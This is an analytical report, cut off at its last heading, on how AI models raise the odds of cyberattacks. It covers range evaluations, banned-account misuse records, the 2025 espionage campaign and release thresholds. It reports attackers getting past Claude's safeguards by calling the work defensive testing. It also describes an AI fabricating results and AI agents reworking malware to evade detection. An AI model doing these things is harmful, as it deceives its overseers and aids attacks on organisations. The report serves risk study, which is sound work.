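Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 is now a year old, and Google has released much stronger models since. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still has a chapter on cyberattacks, which runs from threat models to an assessment against the critical level. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model released later that month as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art skills in cybersecurity and long tasks. The 13 chains are long tasks, so Gemini 3 Pro's failure on them is a poor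 guide to what Google's models can do today. An AI that can finish whole attacks also lowers the cost of every phase, which on the survey's figures would save an attacker far more than perfect weaponization.

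## A simulated company network: calculated and measured chances of a full attack

Cyberattacks are easier to study than nuclear terrorism because researchers can build a small network of computers, set an AI model to break into it, and repeat the attempt as often as their budget allows. Experts can calculate the chance of a full attack by estimating the chance of success at each phase and multiplying the estimates, or testers can measure it by counting how many runs reach the end. In a July 2026 comparison of two such figures, the measured chance was seven times the calculated one.

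### Nine attacks on paper

The estimates come from nine models by Murray and colleagues, each describing one kind of attacker targeting one kind of victim. Each model divides the attack into ATT&CK tactics and gives each tactic a starting probability of success for an attacker who uses little or no AI. The team took these probabilities from threat reports and past cases, and an expert in the relevant kind of attack reviewed each model.

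To add the effect of AI, the team tied the probabilities to two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts estimated how much an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at each tactic. The human experts did this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They gave ranges, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from everyone's ranges and combined them into a distribution of possible results.

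The language models that stood in for experts on the other eight attacks also estimated the ransomware attack, and their probabilities were close to those of the human experts. But they expected much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers, so their estimate of the total risk was lower, and the difference grew as the test tasks got harder. Human panels would therefore probably have given higher totals for the other eight attacks, though nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth.

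In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. It rose further when the team assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in both sets. The gains varied a lot within each tactic, even within execution, impact and initial access, where they were largest. AI helped weak attackers more in some models and strong attackers more in others.

Anterola and colleagues put the best score on Cybench, one of the two measures, at about 93%, so it is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

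### Sharing out the credit

Murray and colleagues also report how much of the increase in harm each term of their formula accounts for. Splitting up the increase is difficult because the terms multiply. Suppose AI makes three steps of an attack 1.1, 1.5 and 2 times as likely to succeed. The whole chain becomes 3.3 times as likely to succeed, an increase of 230%. The separate gains are 10%, 50% and 100%, which add up to 160%. The other 70 percentage points come from the gains multiplying one another, so they don't belong to any one step.

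Logarithms get round this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln 3.3 = ln 1.1 + ln 1.5 + ln 2

| Step | Gain | Logarithm of the gain | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 times | 0.0953 | 8% |
| Second | 1.5 times | 0.4055 | 34% |
| Third | 2 times | 0.6931 | 58% |
| Whole chain | 3.3 times | 1.1939 | 100% |

The shares always add up to 100% and don't depend on the order of the steps. If AI makes a step less likely to succeed, that step's share is negative. For example, if one step's chance of success doubles and another's falls to 0.8 of its old value, their shares are 147% and minus 47%. Righetti thought AI might lower the chance of success at the operational stage by bringing less able people to it.

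The step with the largest share is where AI helped most, but it may not be the bottleneck. The third step's share is 58% whether its probability rose from 0.5 to 1 or from 0.01 to 0.02. In the first case the attacker can't improve any further at that step, and in the second the attacker still usually fails at it.

### The Last Ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures full attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its range The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

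The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI records how many of the 32 steps each run completes. The table combines AISI's results with those collected by Anterola and colleagues and those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

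| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | | | 6 of 10 |
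| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models as of July 2026 | | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The newer version's result comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also gives GPT-5.5 three completed runs instead of two. Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and six completed runs, but they seem to have combined two versions of the model. Six completed runs account for 192 steps, so if ten runs averaged 22 steps, the four failed runs would have averaged only seven steps, far fewer than much weaker models completed.

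How far a model gets on average is also different from how often it finishes the chain. Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never finished. Mythos Preview, released two months later, got six steps further on average and finished three times in ten. Such sudden changes are likely because the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of passing each step. A model that passes each of 32 steps with a probability of 0.9 finishes 3% of the time. Increasing that probability by 10%, to 0.99, raises the chance of finishing to 72%.

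As with Gemini 3 Pro, success at single tasks did not fully carry over to whole attack chains. The first version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, but finished only 30% of its runs on the range. The newer version solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks every time but failed four in ten runs on the range.

### Where runs stopped

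Earlier models mostly got stuck at lateral movement and exfiltration, according to AISI research cited by Anterola and colleagues. This differs from the paper estimates, in which experts expected AI to help most with initial access, execution and impact. The two findings are compatible because a model on the range already has initial access, so the range cannot show whether AI has made that phase easier.

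A stall also doesn't show what the model lacked. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that such a model may lack the skill for that step or may be unable to keep planning and working for so long. A missing skill is a bottleneck at one phase, and better advice or a better tool might remove it. Poor persistence makes every later step harder, much as poor management did in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of weapons programmes.

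A range's name can mislead readers about where a model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs.

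Some runs stop because they exhaust their token budget. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this effect on The Last Ones and six other tests. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a small budget may miss much of the progress from one generation to the next. Splitting a budget among several short attempts helped less on software and mathematics tasks where the model's earlier work stays in place than it did on quiz questions. Splitting also suits tests like the range less well than quiz questions, because a fresh attempt at an attack has to start again from the first step.

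AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost about $5,000 at the salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed in their survey. A model that finished one run in ten at $85 a run would cost $850 per completed attack, about a sixth as much. That saving is worthwhile if the nine failed runs have no other consequences, which is true on the range but much less true in a company with a security team.

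### 0.084 against 0.60

Anterola and colleagues calculated the chance of a full takeover of a company network by multiplying phase estimates from Murray and colleagues' ransomware model. They compared the product with Mythos Preview's six completed runs out of ten. The last column of the table uses logarithms to divide up the chain's difficulty in the way that the earlier example divided up gains. (Anterola and colleagues treat reconnaissance as certain to succeed, so it adds nothing.)

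| Phase | Step probability | Share of the chain's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 21% |
| Execution | 0.50 | 28% |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 14% |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 17% |
| Collection | 0.90 | 4% |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 7% |
| Impact | 0.80 | 9% |
| Whole chain | 0.084 | 100% |

They describe 0.084 and 0.60 as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. But the estimates are for criminals attacking small and medium-sized businesses, while the measurement is for one AI model attacking one undefended network. The source of the gap still matters, because people will keep using cyber ranges to judge real danger and expert estimates to judge what no range covers.

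Mythos Preview finished six of its ten runs, and luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between that result and the calculated chance of 0.084. If 0.084 were the true chance, the model would finish six or more runs out of ten about once in 18,000 such tests. Ten runs still leave a wide margin, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.88, so the gap could be as small as threefold. The gap also depends on the model. The calculated figure is too low for Mythos Preview, very close to Kimi K3's one run in ten, and too high for Opus 4.6, which never finished. A fixed estimate could have been about right for only a few months of 2026.

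Anterola and colleagues suspect that the borrowed phases explain the gap between the calculated and measured chances, because a ransomware attack and a network takeover have different decisive phases. They tried a range of values for lateral movement and exfiltration, where the earlier models had stalled, but the product stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. These two phases make up 24% of the chain's difficulty. Even if both were certain to succeed, the product would rise only to 0.15, a quarter of the chance measured on the simulated network.

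#### Where the chain begins and ends

Some of the gap arises because the two chains include different steps. The range gives the model access to the network, so initial access should count as certain, which raises the product from 0.084 to 0.14. The range also ends when the model controls the network, before the damage or extortion that follows in a ransomware attack. Leaving out this impact step as well raises the product to 0.17.

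On a log scale, the starting point accounts for 26% of the gap and the end point for 11%. The remaining 63% is a factor of about 3.4, spread over the five phases that both chains share. To match the measured result, the model would need an average chance of 0.90 at each of those phases, but the experts' figures average 0.70.

#### Linked steps

Estimates that ignore the links between steps come out too low, as they did with Mueller's twenty barriers. This effect is limited, because a chain can't succeed more often than its hardest step. Execution has a probability of 0.50, so the chain's chance would be at most 0.50 even if the steps were perfectly linked, with the same attackers passing or failing all of them. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 0.50 from 0.60.

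However, such links usually come from differences in skill between attackers, and on the range the same model attacks the same network each time. The steps of a single run can still be linked, for instance if a thorough search at the start makes everything afterwards easier. Differences in skill between criminals can't explain why this model did so well, but they are a reason to think that 0.084 is too low for real criminals.

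#### Second tries and silent alarms

A model attacking the range can retry a failed phase until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. AISI and CAISI both warn that the network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

Giving each of the five shared phases a second, independent attempt nearly closes the gap. It raises the chance of success in each phase, for example from 0.50 to 0.75 for execution and from 0.65 to 0.88 for lateral movement, and raises the product from 0.17 to 0.58. The experts' estimates and the range result are therefore compatible if the experts had in mind an attacker who gets one chance at each phase. This doesn't prove that retries are the explanation, since other combinations of assumptions would also give about 0.6.

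Now suppose that the attacker can try each phase without limit, but that every failed try has a chance d of alerting someone who ends the attack. A phase that succeeds with probability p on each try then succeeds overall with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing all five phases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
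| 1 | 0.17 |

The same five estimates give a chance of a full attack between 17% and 100%, depending on how well the defenders monitor the network. A 60% success rate measured on an unmonitored network is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success against a company with good monitoring, even if the model's skills are the same in both cases.

In the first half of 2026, there was reason to think that attacks by AI models would be detected. In March, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed that these attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, found that models left warning signs when they faced defences, that their results varied a lot from run to run, and that they struggled with the long series of steps after the first break-in.

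Anterola and colleagues nevertheless use the range result to estimate real-world harm. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. Attacks on large companies, with a success rate of 0.60, account for $18 billion of that. Using the product, 0.084, instead would cut that part to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion. Their baseline for the same attacks without AI, 0.50, is also far above the product, although they chose it to make the worldwide total add up. A success rate for attacks on companies that fight back would be more useful than either 0.60 or 0.084.

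### A harder range

By July, four closed models (those that only their developers can run and modify) had finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 had done so once. AISI had already started building harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

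GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence. The planted route on The Last Ones had been a plausible reason for the high measured figures, since a network with a deliberate way through is easier to attack than one without. The Zero Energy results make that explanation much weaker for the newest models.

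Other explanations for the result remain possible, because no security team was watching and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result measures what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. The NCSC still responded by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

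Once a model completes every run on an undefended network, none of the phases there can be a bottleneck, and the limit must come from something the range leaves out, such as a security team or better-protected products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, bears on the second possibility. Irregular gave the model objectives against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no set route. GPT-6 Astra, which had completed every run on Zero Energy, had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from test tasks, so they can't simply be used as step probabilities in the formula.

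## Recorded intrusions: the stages attackers hand to AI

Cyber ranges show what models can do in researchers' tests, but not what criminals and spies ask them to do. AI companies can read some of these requests, from accounts they later ban. Their records are the best evidence of which stages attackers hand to AI, but weaker evidence of which stages had been holding attackers back.

### A year of banned accounts

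*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the ATT&CK techniques, and sorted them by tactic. This gave 13,873 observations across all fourteen tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
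|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, in any form | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Attackers most often used AI to build tools and hide them. Google's experts had estimated that building the tool was the most expensive phase of a large attack, so attackers may well be handing over the work that costs them most. But these models are best at writing code, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so malware would probably have ranked near the top whichever step was hardest for attackers.

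The 6.5% for lateral movement is a share of all 832 attackers, but an attacker needs lateral movement only after getting into a network. If only 108 of them got in, the 54 who used AI for lateral movement would be half of those who had any use for it. The share should be calculated from the number who got in, but a company that sees only the requests often can't know that number.

Anthropic's two accounts of the mapping differ in emphasis. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a shift from breaking into systems towards working inside them. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. In the other account, Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and add that attackers' preference for the early stages remained stable all year. Privilege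 escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact together made up only 8.7% of the observations.

Anthropic's risk score, which rates each account from 0 to 100, changed more. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Guru and colleagues chose not to multiply these because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero, and Anthropic wants to catch such people early. They acknowledge that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The score also gives a high weight to hands-on techniques such as lateral movement, so the finding that the riskiest accounts use them seems partly a result of the scoring.

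### Who gets caught

Better detection may explain some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues concede. Suppose 100 accounts use AI for live intrusions and 900 use it only to write tools. If the company catches 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, its records will contain 30 live intruders among 120 accounts, or 25%. If it then learns to catch 60% of the live intruders, their share of the records rises to 40%, although their true share is still 10%.

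Anthropic also selected the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned, choosing those it knew enough about to do the mapping. Attackers who split their work among several companies' models, or run a model on their own computers, leave an incomplete record or none. The 12,000 misuse attempts that Google DeepMind researchers started from have the same problem. A stage may also look unpopular because the model's safeguards block requests for help with it.

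### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
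|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and told the model that this was defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly everything, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing flaws | Found them, tested them and wrote reports | Approved the move to a real break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected and tried out credentials | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
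| Collecting data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Everything | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which makes this a case of execution uplift. If people would otherwise have done that work, and the AI's labour was almost free, each operator could run five to ten times as many intrusions.

Human approvals were probably not what held the group back. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Even at ten minutes of review for every hour of AI work, one person could keep seven intrusions going, and five people could cover all 30 targets. Most of the targets kept the group out, which suggests that getting in was still hard. The AI also invented results, such as credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check them. Anthropic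 called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of the account. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several told reporters that AI agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic's report applied the 80 to 90% figure to tactical operations, while its website applied it to the whole campaign.

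Models now finish whole simulated attacks unaided, which answers the doubt about what agents can do. Beaumont was right that the methods were familiar, and Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on common open-source tools. But a group that knows what to do can still lack the labour to do it. The doubt about the evidence is more serious. A columnist for SC Media noted within a day that disclosures like this usually come with statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Only Anthropic could see how the group had used Claude. Governments have not supplied independent evidence either. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, also relies on AI companies' own analyses for its statement that attackers use AI in real operations.

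### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) identifies two former limits on cyber operations, the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled people to use them. Its cases suggest that AI has eased both. A team that included two Chinese undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month through automated research on network equipment. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political organisations, media outlets and suppliers, and broke into at least 14. In another case, criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

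Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, so 14 out of 42 isn't a typical success rate. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. The company also says that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step. Automation lets attackers do more at once, but one well-chosen victim can matter more than dozens chosen carelessly.

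Google's reports show how little one company can see of attackers' use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. The group inferred this from the style of the code and didn't think the AI was Google's own Gemini. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password, because the exploit bypassed only the second login check.

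By November, at least one operation had dropped the human approvals too. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found a system that attacked French media, entertainment and education websites with nobody involved at any stage of the intrusion. The system works from the fixes that software makers publish and attacks those who haven't installed them. Some of its models run on the attackers' own machines, so no AI company can cut them off by banning an account. It also leaves plenty of traces, because its builders gave up stealth for speed.

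### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Finding and exploiting software flaws is the strongest candidate for a bottleneck that AI has eased. This work used to take experts months, and it is where the 2026 models improved most visibly. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

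Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had found in open-source software and rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them.

Its public ledger of open-source flaws shows the same problem growing. The later figures in the table come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws.

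| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the AI reported | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 75 (high and critical only) | 202 | 217 |

Fixes make up fewer than 1% of findings (217 of 37,966), but maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, fix a larger share of the flaws reported to them. In September, only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed roughly a tenth of those. Checking and reporting were as much of a bottleneck as fixing. Since then the ledger has grown by 4,600 entries and the fixes by 15, which points more clearly to fixing as the main limit.

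The ledger probably undercounts fixes, since Anthropic says that some maintainers patch without announcing it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Some findings also need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

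Companies that fix their own code are much quicker. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Volunteers have a harder time. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a batch of 372 reports about radare2, a program of more than a million lines that pancake maintains almost alone as a hobby. None of the reports looked like a false alarm. The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours, but at one fix a day the batch would take a year.

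### Patches, exploits and the days between

Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Publishing the patch then shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts everyone who hasn't installed it at risk. On 21 October, software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. According to Google's November report, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which didn't work and were probably AI-generated, though attackers need only one that works. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues, so keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready protects users less than it used to.

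Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 25 days to write a working exploit. The organisation is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the exposure rises to 27 days. Cutting the attackers' time from three days to zero would add only three more. Beyond that point, any further change in exposure would depend almost entirely on the defenders. Installing patches in 15 days instead of 30 would reduce the exposure from 27 days to 12.

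Google's count of exploited zero-days suggests that attackers are benefiting too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or about eight a month last year. Earlier this year the rate was 11 a month, and in August it was 22. If no attackers had been short of flaws to exploit, making flaws easier to find should not have raised the number exploited. But the count doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI, and some of the rise may come from defenders using AI to notice more attacks. August is also only one month, and exploited flaws tend to come in clusters.

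### Has the limit moved to attackers' other stages?

One reading of these records is that attackers now have plenty of flaws but lack targets worth attacking, lasting access, and ways to profit from it. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose entries credit Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. The team with the undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and had its own supply of possible zero-days, yet it did hands-on work only against victims in China. The criminals Anthropic described mostly got in with stolen credentials and needed no new flaw. Password thieves were limited by the difficulty of cashing out.

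Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 442 flaws became public because defenders found and reported them, so a low rate of exploitation may mean that this reporting prevented attacks. Attackers may also choose targets themselves because they care about the choice, even if it takes them five minutes, so choosing targets isn't necessarily a bottleneck.

Keeping access is a better candidate for the bottleneck, since the fully automated system that Google found was so noisy, but AI may ease that step too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its tools and reworked the tools when they had. New detections used to slow such a group down, and Anthropic thinks AI could now let attackers recover faster than defenders can respond.

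How much flaws still matter also depends on the victim. If stolen passwords get an attacker into half of all targets, a second, independent route that works 30% of the time raises the chance of getting in from 50% to 65%. Against a well-protected organisation where passwords work only 5% of the time, the same route raises the chance to about 34%, nearly sevenfold. A new flaw therefore adds little for a criminal who will rob anyone but may greatly help a spy targeting one particular ministry.

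The argument that defenders' patching is now the limit is strongest for attackers who don't care whom they hit. They don't need zero-days, because published fixes reveal flaws they can exploit. They can also risk detection, since getting caught at one website doesn't protect the next. Their number of victims depends mostly on how many organisations are slow to install a patch, and a faster model can't change that number much once exploits arrive within days.

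## Company safety thresholds that depend on a bottleneck

Most leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines one of its cyberattack thresholds by a bottleneck, so a judgement about what limits attackers helps determine when the company may release a model and who may use it.

### OpenAI's two levels

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do that either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

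The next level, Critical, covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or one that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. At this level, safeguards also apply during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate ones.

OpenAI uses "bottleneck" here mainly to mean a limit on throughput. Its stated worry is that automation would increase the volume of existing attacks, which is the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula. The definition fits attackers who lack labour or working exploits. It fits the password thieves of 2011 poorly because they were limited by a shortage of money mules. A model that found software flaws for them could meet OpenAI's definition without easing that shortage.

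To apply the definition, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI has a test for each skill and regards high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, so a low score on any one test keeps a model below it.

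GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, and its successor GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI says the successor was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests in February 2026. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out. The margin on the consistency test was small. That test gives a model three tries at each of 34 tasks built on real flaws in web applications, and the score rose from 87% to 90%, or about three more successes in 102 tries.

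OpenAI's definition and its tests don't quite match. A model that could find and exploit serious flaws by itself but couldn't run a whole attack would meet the definition and fail the tests. OpenAI justifies the tests by saying that past attacks needed all three skills, but attackers could supply some of those skills themselves and use the model only to find flaws.

By August, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Other work on Astra continued. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first giving only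 a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from mid-November, still used the High and Critical levels. The card's cyber chapter lists tests for Critical but none for High.

### Google DeepMind's expected harm and Anthropic's missing threshold

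Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), a model reaches the critical level for cyber if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold doesn't mention bottlenecks.

Because this threshold covers attempts, success rates and damage together, Google DeepMind doesn't have to pick the right bottleneck in advance. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, since OpenAI's rule concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the consequences. This would happen with a model that found flaws only for attackers who already had plenty of them.

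OpenAI's tests could also miss a model that mainly makes people better at attacking, because the model works alone in all three. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI's High threshold could cover such a model, since it gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove a bottleneck. In December 2025, OpenAI also explained High more loosely, to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

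Google DeepMind's wording is harder to apply because test scores don't measure expected harm, so its staff have to judge how many more attacks would happen and how bad they would be. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic has not set a cyber threshold, so outsiders have no commitment to check it against. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of its safety policy described dangerous cyber abilities but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these abilities and acts on the results. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of the model's cyber abilities, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card.

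### Arguing from what a model can't do

The case for releasing a model that falls below a threshold is usually an inability argument, which holds that the model can't give dangerous uplift because it can't do a step that a dangerous attack requires. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues set out a version for cyberattacks as a template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An analyst describes the attacks that matter, chooses tasks that represent their necessary steps, and shows that the model fails those tasks.

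Google DeepMind reasons this way when it accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its critical capability levels. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that it expected this to change soon.

The argument is partly right, because a chain can't succeed more often than its hardest step. If attackers pass one step once in 1,000 tries and the model doesn't change that, at most one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. But the uplift can still be large. Suppose the hardest step has a success probability of 0.01 and three others have 0.2 each, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.00008. A model that perfected the three easier steps would raise that to 0.01, a 125-fold increase. With 10,000 attempts a year, expected successes would rise from about one to 100, even though the model didn't help with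 the hardest step. The argument therefore works only if the hardest step's success rate is low enough for the number of attempts.

#### Alternative routes

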